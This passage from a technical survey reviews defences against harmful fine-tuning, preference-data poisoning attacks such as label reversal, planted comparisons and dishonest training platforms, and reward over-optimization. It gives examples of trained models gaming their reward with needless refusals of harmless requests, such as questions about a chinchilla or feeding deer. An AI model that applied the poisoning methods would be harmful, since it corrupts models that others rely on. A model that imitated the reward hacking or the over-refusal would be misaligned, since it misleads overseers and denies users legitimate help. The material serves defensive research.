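The choice of defence depends on who controls the later training. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. A customer's data may include harmful examples, but the company runs the training and can add a safeguard.

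Wang and colleagues designed such a safeguard, called PACT, which penalises the model during fine-tuning if its confidence in the 50 safety tokens drifts from the original model's. They tested it by training the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on three ordinary tasks with some harmful examples mixed in. Before this training, the model gave unsafe answers to 7% of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

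| Task | Unsafe answers, ordinary training | Unsafe answers, PACT | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 29.5% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Film reviews | 95.0% | 20.5% | 95.9% | 92.8% |
| News topics | 95.0% | 13.5% | 89.9% | 89.1% |

PACT prevented most of the damage but lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points. The harmful examples clearly caused the damage on the news task, since ordinary training without them raised the rate only from 7% to 8%. This experiment therefore gives little support to the warning that harmless data also weakens safety.

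The concentration of safety in a few tokens explains only part of PACT's success. When Wang and colleagues added its components one at a time on the news task, a penalty on the whole vocabulary left 73% of answers unsafe. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens reduced this to 69%, and giving more weight to the most important ones reduced it to 51.5%. The largest improvement, to 10.5%, came from changing the reference. A harmful example can lower the original model's confidence in a refusal, so PACT also uses the predictions that model makes without the user's request.

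Wang and colleagues tested PACT with ordinary training on examples, not with a hostile reward. PACT also can't protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker who runs the training can leave out the penalty. Any protection for such a model has to be in the weights before release.

Cao (2025), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, proposes a defence of this kind called reward neutralization. It exploits the fact that GRPO gets no training signal from a prompt when all the answers receive the same reward. Cao trains the model to respond to dangerous requests with very short refusals that contain no explanation or advice. The aim is for a hostile reward to score all these refusals the same.

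Cao tested the defence on three open models and two subjects, biochemical hazards and cybercrime. Cao trained each model with a reward that favoured harmful text, once with the defence and once without, and measured the harmfulness of its answers to new requests on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Model | Undefended, before | Undefended, after | Defended, before | Defended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
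| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gap is large for all three models, but the same scoring function provided both the hostile reward and the measured results. A high score may therefore partly reflect text that exploits the scorer. In the one pair of answers Cao prints from late in training, the undefended model repeats vague phrases about unstable chemicals and gives no usable instructions. The defended model replies "As a responsible Bulletin Premiere Saved", which is harmless but isn't a refusal. A low score can therefore come from a model that no longer produces sensible text on the subject.

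The defended Qwen model's score was also still rising when the test ended, from 0.1 a quarter of the way through to 1.5 at the halfway point and 2.0 at the end. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests a reason. Because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 0.1 produce exactly the same advantages as rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1:

$$-0.58,\quad -0.58,\quad -0.58,\quad +1.73$$

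The defence therefore works fully only if all refusals receive equal rewards, not just low ones, because small differences could slowly move the policy.

Cao argues that the principle should hold for any hostile reward and any reinforcement-learning algorithm, but the experiments used only GRPO, and the evidence comes from a single preprint by an independent researcher. The experiments also didn't measure whether the defended models could still answer ordinary questions about chemistry or computer security. A model that answered them all with a four-word refusal would resist the attack but be of little use to a student or a network engineer.

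Toxic language would be harder to protect against in this way. A developer can have the model give the same short refusal to every request for a weapon. But toxic text can follow a harmless prompt, such as the first half of a sentence from a news article, where the model has to write full and varied answers. Those answers get different scores, so a hostile reward could again steer the model toward toxic text.

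## Corrupted preference data

Only someone who controls the training run can set an openly hostile reward. Someone who can alter only some of the preference comparisons has much less power but may still influence the finished model, because the reward model learns from the comparisons and the policy learns from the reward model. Researchers call this kind of deliberate corruption preference poisoning.

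### One reversed label

Take the calm and the insulting reply from the Bradley–Terry example, at the point where the reward model scores them 1.5 and −0.5. The difference z is 2. With the correct label, the loss is 0.13 and training pushes the scores apart with a gradient of 0.12. If someone swaps the label, the loss is 2.13 and training pulls the scores together with a gradient of 0.88, about seven times as strong. The total change is 0.12 + 0.88 = 1, and it is the same whatever the reward model has learned so far:

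$$\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)}_{\text{push apart, lost}} + \underbrace{\sigma(z)}_{\text{pull together, gained}} = 1$$

Other comparisons can then weaken the effect of a reversed label. Suppose the data contain 100 comparisons of this kind and k of them have reversed labels. The loss is lowest when the reward difference is log((100 − k)/k), which is 4.60 for one reversal, 2.94 for five and 0.85 for thirty. The calm reply keeps the higher reward until half the labels are wrong. The effect depends on the share of reversals among similar comparisons, so even a small share of the whole dataset can matter on a subject that few comparisons cover.

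Training the policy can amplify the error that corrupted labels leave in the reward model. Suppose 525 of 1,000 raters prefer a calm reply and 475 prefer an insulting one, which gives a reward difference of 0.10. If the base model finds the two replies equally likely and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1, the optimal policy chooses the calm reply 73% of the time. Reversing 50 labels swaps the two counts and lowers that share to 27%. With β = 1, the same reversal would lower it only from 52.5% to 47.5%. If 990 raters had preferred the calm reply, reversing 50 of their labels would shrink the reward difference, but the policy with β = 0.1 would still almost never choose the insult.

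The effect also depends on what the policy writes. If the samples include the kind of text that the corrupted reward favours, and developers train the next version on the highest-scoring samples, the effect can grow with each round. A critic does not prevent this, because it learns to predict the corrupted reward. DPO has no separate reward model, so reversed labels affect the policy's training directly.

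### Noise, poisoning and untrustworthy platforms

Preference data can contain random labelling noise even without an attacker, because raters misread answers, click the wrong button or disagree with one another. Purely random errors weaken a preference without reversing it. If 90% of raters prefer one answer and 30% of labels flip at random, the recorded share is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. A developer who knows the error rate can recover the original share, since (0.66 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.9.

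An attacker poisons data to achieve a particular goal, so the errors aren't spread evenly and this correction fails. The attacker must be able to change some labels, as a paid rater could, or add comparisons to a dataset that others will use. The attacker doesn't need access to training, but most published attacks assume the attacker can read the whole dataset.

An untrustworthy training platform has far more access, because it receives the user's full dataset and runs the training code. It can alter labels after the upload, so inspecting the user's own copy would not reveal the changes. The platform could also switch off any defence that is part of the training, so the user would have to test the finished model independently.

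### The first attacks

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied a dishonest rater who wants a model to give longer answers, which cost more when a company charges by the token. The rater also wants the model to stay safe, so that nobody notices. They reversed 5% of the harmlessness labels in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, trained a reward model on the altered data and used it in PPO on LLaMA-7B. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, and 73% of the answers were longer than those of a model trained on the original labels. They also tested a model with 13 billion parameters.

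Harmful answers also became more common, although toxicity was not the target. For several versions of the experiment, the table shows how often each reward model picked the safer of two answers and how often an automatic moderation model judged the trained policy's answers harmful.

| Labels | Reward model accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.92% | 7.41% |
| 5% reversed, loosely targeted | 69.86% | 13.65% |
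| 5% reversed, targeted, version A | 68.95% | 9.90% |
| 5% reversed, targeted, version B | 65.40% | 8.31% |
| 5% reversed, targeted, version C | 65.76% | 16.67% |

A more accurate reward model did not reliably lead to a safer policy. The loosely targeted reversals left accuracy almost unchanged but nearly doubled the share of harmful answers. Versions B and C had almost equal accuracy, yet C led to twice as many harmful answers. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since PPO results vary between runs. The moderation model had also helped to prepare version B, which may make B look safer than it is.

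A variant that tied the longer answers to one common type of question supports the same conclusion. On that type, the reward model's accuracy fell from 71% to 60%, but harmful answers rose only from 1.9% to 2.6%. On all other questions, accuracy stayed at about 70%, while harmful answers rose from 8.5% to 14.3%. Wang and colleagues leave the reason open, but a likely one is that developers measure accuracy on existing answers, whereas PPO leads the policy to write new answers that score highly, which the reward model may misjudge.

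*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack in which the attacker adds comparisons without changing the existing ones. The aim was to make a model mention a chosen company or group favourably or unfavourably. The added comparisons made up 1% to 5% of the data. The policy had 11 billion parameters and the reward model had 3 billion. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote 32 answers per prompt, and the answer with the highest reward became training data for the next round.

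By their criteria, the attack succeeded in 18 of 24 cases. For favourable mentions, the policy often ended up including the planted content in nearly every answer. Unfavourable mentions were harder to induce, and in five cases they appeared in at most 3% of answers even after the third round. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the attack. These results show that corruption can grow during training, but the team tested opinions about named subjects and didn't measure toxicity.

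*LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) studies a platform that secretly corrupts the preference data of a hypothetical user who wants to reduce hate speech. About a quarter of the 6,192 comparisons in the dataset involved hate speech. Entezami and Naseh reversed the preference labels on 25% to 100% of these, or 6% to 25% of the whole dataset. When they reversed all of them, one small reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's fell from 66.7% to 63.4%.

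They then trained GPT-2 policies of 117 to 762 million parameters. A reward model trained on the original labels generally gave the resulting text lower scores, though the pattern varied by model size. This is weak evidence about hate speech in the output, because that reward model was right on only about two in three comparisons and no people rated the text.

### How many reversals an attack needs

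These experiments show that some attacks work, but not how large an attack must be. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, address this for DPO on a fixed dataset. They study a log-linear policy, which describes each answer by a fixed list of numbers ψ, called features, and learns only a weight for each number. Reversing one label then changes the gradient by

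$$\Delta g = \beta\,\big(\psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the constant change of 1 from the Bradley–Terry loss, multiplied by β and by the difference between the two answers' features. It doesn't depend on the current weights, so an attacker can calculate the effect of a set of reversals before training begins, and a defender can calculate which outcomes the attacker can't achieve.

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular policy. Let G be the strength with which the clean data pull the weights away from that policy (the length of the gradient there), and let ε be the remaining pull that the attacker will tolerate. The reversals have to cancel the rest. A feature list has a length of at most 1, so one reversal contributes at most 2β, and the number of reversals K must satisfy

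$$K \ge \frac{G - \varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

With G = 8, ε = 0 and β = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 40 reversals. More may be necessary, because reversals that pull in different directions don't add up fully. No attack with K reversals can succeed if

$$(G-\varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

where B is the largest effect of any single reversal and μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two most similar effects align. With B = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, the right-hand side for 100 reversals is 43.6. The left-hand side is 64, so even 100 reversals can't reach this target. A separate condition, based on the combined strength of all the effects, can also rule out an attack.

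Each limit is calculated for one target policy, so it doesn't rule out an attack aimed at another harmful policy. The calculation also requires the clean data, which a developer who suspects tampering may not have. Because μ comes from the two most similar effects, a single pair of near-duplicate comparisons can push it close to 1, and the second condition then adds nothing to the first. An attack may still be impossible when the conditions fail, but determining whether it is impossible is computationally hard in general.

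Yang and colleagues also tested their attacks on comparisons from Reddit, reversing 7 of 50 labels in one test and 10 of 401 in another. They built each target from a known set of reversals, so a successful attack was guaranteed to exist. In the smaller test, the attacks found all seven reversals, and the retrained policy ended about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. This supports the mathematics but gives little indication of how often a harmful target would be reachable. In an ordinary neural network, the effect of reversing a label generally changes as the weights change, so the limits don't apply directly.

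### Separate data for the reward model and the policy

In *Best-of-Venom*, the planted answers appeared in both the policy's initial training data and the reward model's comparison data. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest taking the two datasets from different sources, or at least using a trusted source for the reward model. This defence assumes an attacker can't corrupt both datasets.

This was tested only indirectly. A clean reward model chose the best answers from the corrupted policies, but no policy was trained on those choices. The clean model picked few answers with planted content at first, but it picked more of them once they made up most of a policy's answers.

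A clean reward model doesn't always protect well against planted answers. In 65% of cases on the Reddit data, it scored the planted answer higher than the one people had preferred, perhaps because a capable language model had written the planted answer. On a dataset of assistant conversations, it did so in only 22% of cases.

The study doesn't measure the defence's drawbacks when the data is clean. Splitting one dataset gives each model fewer examples, and collecting a second means paying more raters. The defence may also help less against toxicity than against planted opinions. If only the reward model is corrupted, the attack depends on the policy already writing the text the attacker wants fairly often. A language model may seldom mention a particular company unprompted, but language models produce some toxic text even without an attack, and a corrupted reward could amplify it.

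### Filtering by loss

A reversed label often contradicts what the reward model has learned from the other comparisons, so the loss on that comparison tends to be high. Wang and colleagues tried removing the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss and retraining the model. This filter assumes that altered labels produce higher loss than unaltered ones.

On LLaMA-7B with 5% of the labels reversed, the filter weakened the attack. The share of answers longer than the clean model's fell from 73% to 65%, and the average length fell from 86 to 77 tokens. But the share of harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%, although the new reward model was about as accurate as the original (69.93% against 69.92%).

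One explanation is that the filter also removed honest comparisons that were hard to learn. A half-trained reward model may still score an insulting reply higher than a calm one, which gives the correct label a high loss. Politely worded prejudice could cause the same kind of mistake, and the filter would then discard the examples that could correct it. The filter might also discard the judgements of a minority of raters.

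A successful attack can make the problem worse. As the model fits the altered labels, its loss rises on the honest comparisons that contradict them. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) makes this point about a related method, which gives less weight to comparisons with a high loss.

Wang and colleagues do not report testing the filter on unaltered labels, so how much harm it does to clean data is unknown. A developer using the filter to remove 5% of a clean dataset would lose only untampered comparisons, most of them difficult.

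### Limiting what any comparison can do

The method that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026 removes the K comparisons with the largest possible effect, or gives them less weight in a softer version, without trying to identify altered labels. In a log-linear policy, swapping the two answers in a comparison reverses the direction of its effect but not its size, so the developer can calculate how much each comparison could matter without knowing whether its label was altered.

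The method assumes that the developer knows an upper limit K on the number of reversals. The guarantee no longer holds if the true number is above K, and the method throws away useful data if the true number is far below it. The theory also assumes that the weights stay within a bounded region during training.

Let N be the number of comparisons, S the sum of the K largest possible effects, and δ the largest effect among the comparisons that remain. The gradient then differs from the one on the full clean data by at most

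$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta + S}{N}}_{\text{cost of removal}} + \underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{surviving attack}}$$

With N = 1,000, K = 100, S = 150 and δ = 0.5, the surviving attack contributes at most 0.056, compared with S/N = 0.15 for ordinary DPO. But removal itself can add up to 0.20. This simple form of the bound is always looser than the one for ordinary DPO because it already contains S/N. Removal may actually add far less than 0.20, so experiments are needed to determine whether it helps.

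The main test used 160,000 Reddit comparisons, and each attack reversed 30% of the labels. The table shows the KL divergence from a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the clean data, so 0 means no change.

| Training data | Ordinary DPO | Removal | Reduced weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, but K set to 30% | 0 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 30% reversed at random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.037 |
| 30% reversed, all among the removed comparisons | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |

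In the last row, which is the best case for removal, the defence deleted every altered label, so the only harm left was what the defence itself does on clean data. The gains against random noise were small.

Removal alone didn't help against an attack aimed at a particular policy. The weights ended 32.3 units from the clean solution, compared with 30.7 for ordinary DPO. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights reduced the distance to 21.2. KL divergence was 0.130 with the penalty alone and 0.118 with both, a 9% reduction.

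In further tests on three datasets, the versions with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were reversed. At lower rates, the penalty could do more harm than good. The same may be true against the main attacks in *RLHFPoison* and *Best-of-Venom*, which involved only 1% to 5% of the data. The policies in the main test only ranked existing answers, using features from a small text encoder. The results measure closeness to the clean policy and don't show whether a language model would write less toxic text.

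### From experiments to real pipelines

These studies are realistic in some ways. Comparisons are expensive to collect, so developers often use public datasets, and few users of a training platform check its code. Entezami and Naseh note that TRL, the Hugging Face library, had more than 8 million downloads by early 2025. The figure shows that such tools are widely used, but it isn't evidence that anyone has tampered with TRL.

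The access that *RLHFPoison* assumes is less realistic. Its attack used the whole dataset, while a single rater usually sees only a small part of one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and call for studies of attackers with partial access. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 13 billion parameters. Results from one fixed dataset may not apply to a company that combines several sources and collects new comparisons as the policy changes.

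Researchers staged the attacks in all five studies, so the results show what altered comparisons can do but not how often anyone alters them. Yang and colleagues describe their 30% rate as a stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. The sign error at OpenAI was a real accident, but it involved no corrupted labels.

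## Where steering fails and how far the measurements can be trusted

Steering can go wrong even when annotators report their preferences honestly and the reward has the right sign. A reward model only estimates what people want, and a policy optimized hard enough against this estimate will produce text that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking. It also limits how far the published results can be trusted, because many studies measured success with the same scorer that supplied the training reward.

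### A rising score and falling quality

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

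The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β come from fitting the data, and this β is not the KL penalty weight. The fitted curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ for reinforcement learning.

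The table shows best-of-n for invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, assuming that the proxy score grows in proportion to d. The number of answers, n, comes from the best-of-n formula $\text{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$.

| KL | Answers per prompt | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 150 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| 16 | 24 million | 4.0 | 0.80 |

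A developer who watched only the proxy score would see steady progress even as actual quality fell. In this example, choosing the best of 20 answers never gets near the peak in quality. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy because every update builds on the last. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

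Part of the gap between the scores is unavoidable. Suppose the proxy score $\hat X$ is the true quality X plus an independent random error Z, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[\hat X]\big)\,\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

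If quality and error vary equally, half of every gain in score is a real gain in quality, so quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Since the gold score did fall, the errors can't all have been of this kind. One likely cause is that the policy produces kinds of text that appeared in few comparisons, where the reward model's errors are larger and point in one direction.

In these experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not over-optimize more. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

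They also found that more comparisons reduced over-optimization, but they gave no formula for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit. In a simplified model where the quality of possible answers is independent and normally distributed, the gain Δ over the base model satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

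where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model can't raise this limit.

With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1, that point comes at a KL divergence of 9.9. Ten times as many comparisons move it to 12.2 and raise the limit on the gain by only 11%. If only one possible answer in 1,000 is relevant to the prompt, the point comes at 3.0 with 10,000 comparisons. A policy may therefore over-optimize much sooner on a subject that few comparisons cover.

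Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of the logarithm explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The prompts came from a general collection that included code and mathematics, so the results support the shape of the curve but don't establish a safe limit for toxicity training.

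*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these results, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting the objective for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

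### Refusals, stock warnings and repetition

In safety training, over-optimization often produces excessive caution. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. When a user who was thinking of getting a pet chinchilla asked for information, the base model described the animal, but the model trained against an ordinary reward model refused, invoked respect for human dignity and the rule of law, and urged the user to seek support. It gave similar replies to questions about the value of imported cars and how to put out food for wild deer. The reply about deer ended by repeating the same phrase about reaching out for help over and over.

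A toxicity classifier would probably rate all three replies as harmless. They resemble the BlenderBot chatbot's stock reply and the nearly identical replies that ILQL gave at its strongest setting, which also scored well because they avoided the user's subject.

A small error in the reward can make a model refuse harmless requests. Suppose the reward model gives a stock refusal 1.0 and a useful answer about chinchillas 0.8, and the base model refuses 1% of the time. Training to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. The policy then refuses 7% of the time when β is 0.1, 36% when it is 0.05 and 99.6% when it is 0.02.

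In Miao and colleagues' examples, a KL penalty prevented the needless refusals. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' findings, because a penalty can stop the policy before it passes the peak without raising the peak.

### Filtering what the reward model learns

Miao and colleagues wanted to keep the benefit of the penalty without holding the policy so close to the base model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a short list of numbers s, with some random noise, and computes the reward r(s) from that list alone. Training adds a charge for information to the usual comparison loss:

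$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(s_w) - r(s_l)\big) + \eta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \text{KL}\big(p(s \mid y)\,\|\,\psi(s)\big)$$

ψ is a fixed normal distribution, the same for every answer, and η scales the penalty. The penalty grows with the amount of information the list contains about a particular answer. A feature such as length therefore stays in the list only if it improves predictions of the raters' choices enough to outweigh the penalty.

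InfoRM removes information that doesn't help predict raters' choices, but it doesn't remove features that predict those choices for the wrong reason. When raters compare responses to harmful requests, they often prefer the refusal, so phrases typical of refusals help predict their choices. This may explain why InfoRM stopped the late decline in quality on helpfulness prompts but not fully on harmlessness prompts.

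Miao and colleagues therefore add a penalty called IBL during reinforcement learning. It measures how far an answer's list of numbers lies from those of the base model's answers, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(s-\mu)}$$

For a single number, this distance is how many standard deviations the number is from the mean. If the base model's answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 2, an answer at 6 has a distance of 3. The policy can change its wording freely as long as the reward model's summary of the answer stays similar to its summaries of the base model's answers.

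They tested this on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won and lost. The rest were ties.

| Model | Ordinary reward model, harmlessness prompts | Ordinary reward model with KL penalty, harmlessness prompts | Ordinary reward model with KL penalty, helpfulness prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65.8 / 6.4 | 42.8 / 16.1 | 66.3 / 9.6 |
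| Llama 3 8B | 72.9 / 5.6 | 42.1 / 18.8 | 71.2 / 6.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.5 / 7.6 | 45.2 / 20.2 | 76.1 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1 / 4.3 | 33.9 / 27.1 | 64.8 / 11.3 |

The large lead in the first column is partly due to a weak baseline, since few developers would train without a KL penalty. Against an ordinary reward model with the penalty, the lead on harmlessness prompts is much smaller, and for Qwen it is slight. The main benefit is that the policy becomes more helpful for a similar level of caution. InfoRM without IBL lost to the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty on Qwen's harmlessness prompts, by 37.8% to 29.7%.

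### Detecting over-optimization

The same distance can be used as a warning sign during training. If the base model's lists are roughly normally distributed, a chi-squared test gives the probability that an ordinary answer would lie as far out as a new one. Miao and colleagues measure the share of answers for which this probability is below 1%. The share should be about 1% at the start of training, and a sharp rise suggests that the policy has begun to exploit the reward model. In their tests, the rise came when the policy began to produce answers that GPT-4 marked as over-cautious, off-topic or repetitive.

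This alarm works only with InfoRM, because outlying answers in an ordinary reward model's internal representation did not reliably correspond to bad ones. An unusual but excellent answer could also set off the alarm. The evidence relies heavily on GPT-4, which chose the winners and labelled the bad answers.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for over-optimization after training, without access to the original reward. They use the identity behind DPO, which recovers the reward, up to a scale and a constant, from the logarithm of a response's probability after training divided by its probability before. If training moved the probabilities of responses A, B and C from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the logarithms are +0.18, 0 and −0.69. An outsider could infer that the reward favoured A and penalised C.

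For whole answers, Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set of five, where the other four come from the base model. The network's score approximates the hidden reward. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, splits that score into contributions from separate features. The researchers measure these contributions on a few hundred known bad answers and flag any feature whose contribution is more than two standard deviations above its usual level. For excessive caution, they found 19 such features, which represented refusal templates, hedging and stock safety phrases.

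They then retrained the model with the flagged features penalised, and measured refusals of both harmless and harmful requests:

| Training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| IR³, flagged features penalised | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The second column matters because a model can easily refuse less by becoming less safe. Here needless refusals fell by almost two-thirds with no loss of safety, although the repaired model still refused one in 12 harmless requests.

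The flagged part of the score detected over-cautious answers with an AUROC of 0.86, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen over-cautious answer above a randomly chosen normal one 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the original reward. The method needs examples of the failure in advance, so it can't be expected to find an unfamiliar one. Beigi and colleagues also overstate the correlation between the reconstructed and true rewards. Their introduction gives it as at least 0.89 in every set-up, but their results range from 0.81 to 0.89.

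### The cost to speakers of minority dialects

Steering can also make a model worse at a particular kind of language while barely changing its average scores, which is harder for users to notice than a refusal. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) gave detoxified models prompts in different dialects and prompts that mentioned different groups. They found, using both automatic measures and human raters, that detoxification made the models less useful on African American English and on text that mentions minority identities. They traced the problem to misleading correlations in the toxicity datasets, where such language occurs too often in examples labelled as toxic. In the same year, Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind also found that detoxified models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their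 dialects.

An invented example shows how an average can hide this. Suppose steering halves the probability of 3 in 10 tokens in a dialect text and 1 in 50 in a mainstream text, and leaves the rest unchanged. Perplexity then rises by 23% on the dialect text (a factor of $2^{0.3}$) and 1.4% on the mainstream text (a factor of $2^{0.02}$). If 1 in 20 test texts is in dialect, the average increase is about 2.5%, which looks harmless.

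These results come from 2021 models and methods, including PPLM and GeDi, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current models. Recent audits by Mire and colleagues and by Elle found that dialect still affects reward scores, so one possible cause of the effect remains. But the audits scored existing text and didn't test how well a steered model responds to people who write in a dialect. A developer could check this by running the usual quality tests separately on each dialect before and after steering.

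### Automatic scores when toxicity is low

Welbl and colleagues also found that, after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier when it gave a text a high toxicity score. Some of this follows from arithmetic. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

| Truly toxic | Flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
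| 20% | 17.6% | 9% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 71% |

The classifier is equally good in both rows, but few toxic texts remain after steering, so most of the texts it flags are harmless. The measured rate falls to about a sixth of its original value, while the true rate falls to a twentieth, so the automatic score understates the improvement here. Further training would mostly remove harmless texts that the classifier flags, which may include texts with dialect or identity terms.

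The opposite error occurs when the same classifier is used to train and evaluate the policy. Suppose 20% of the base model's texts are toxic, and the classifier catches three-quarters of these and never flags a harmless text. It then flags 15% of all texts and misses 5%. A policy trained never to write flagged text, but otherwise unchanged, would get a perfect score, yet 5 of every 85 texts, or 5.9%, would still be toxic. That share could grow if the missed texts also receive above-average reward for some other reason.

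### Who scored each success

The main studies differ in how far they separate the training reward from the final test.

| Study | Model | Source of the training reward | Evaluator | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (Quark) | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | Perspective | Perspective | Better than GPT-2, tie with PPO on RealToxicityPrompts |
| Liu and colleagues (PPO-MCTS) | GPT-2 Large | Perspective | Perspective | Small lead, possibly chance |
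| Kim and colleagues (CriticControl) | GPT-2 Large | Classifier trained on Jigsaw data | Perspective | Less toxic than GPT-2 and DExperts |
| Snell and colleagues (ILQL) | GPT-2 Small, 0.1 billion | OpenAI's toxicity filter | Same filter | Fewer toxic replies than filtered training |
| Hugging Face (PPO) | 0.1 to 6 billion | Classifier of hateful text | Unnamed classifier | None |
| Villate-Castillo and colleagues (PPO) | BlenderBot, 0.09 billion | Three classifiers | Apparently the same three | None |
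| Dai and colleagues (Safe RLHF) | Alpaca, 7 billion | Models trained on crowdworkers' labels | Crowdworkers and GPT-4 | Main measure of harm |
| Miao and colleagues (InfoRM) | 7 to 8 billion | Reward model trained on comparisons | GPT-4 | None in the main results |
| Einbinder and colleagues (filter) | Three models, up to 8 billion | Labels from Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | None in the main results |
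| Hu and colleagues (sparse steering) | 1 to 14 billion | Reward model | Another reward model, and GPT-4o for some tests | None in the main results |

When the same scorer supplies the reward and evaluates the output, a good result shows that the optimization worked, but not whether the text became less toxic or only toxic in ways the scorer misses. Quark, PPO-MCTS and ILQL therefore depend on human ratings to show that toxicity fell. These ratings generally agree in direction with the automatic scores but show smaller differences between methods.

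A different classifier is a better test if it makes different mistakes. In the example with 5.9% hidden toxicity, a second classifier that independently catches three-quarters of toxic texts would flag 4.4%, while one that learned from similar data and misses the same texts would flag none. CriticControl's test falls between these cases, because Jigsaw supplied both the training data for CriticControl's classifier and the Perspective scores used in the test.

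Among the newer methods, the filter of Einbinder and colleagues has the closest overlap, because Llama 3.1 8B was the labeller, the judge and one of the three models being steered. The comparison with rival methods is more trustworthy than the gain over the base model, because all the rivals used the same critic and so had much the same advantage. The finding that the filter stays closest to the base model's answers is even more trustworthy, because a separate network measured the similarity. Another reward model, built on DeBERTa, scored the general quality of the answers.

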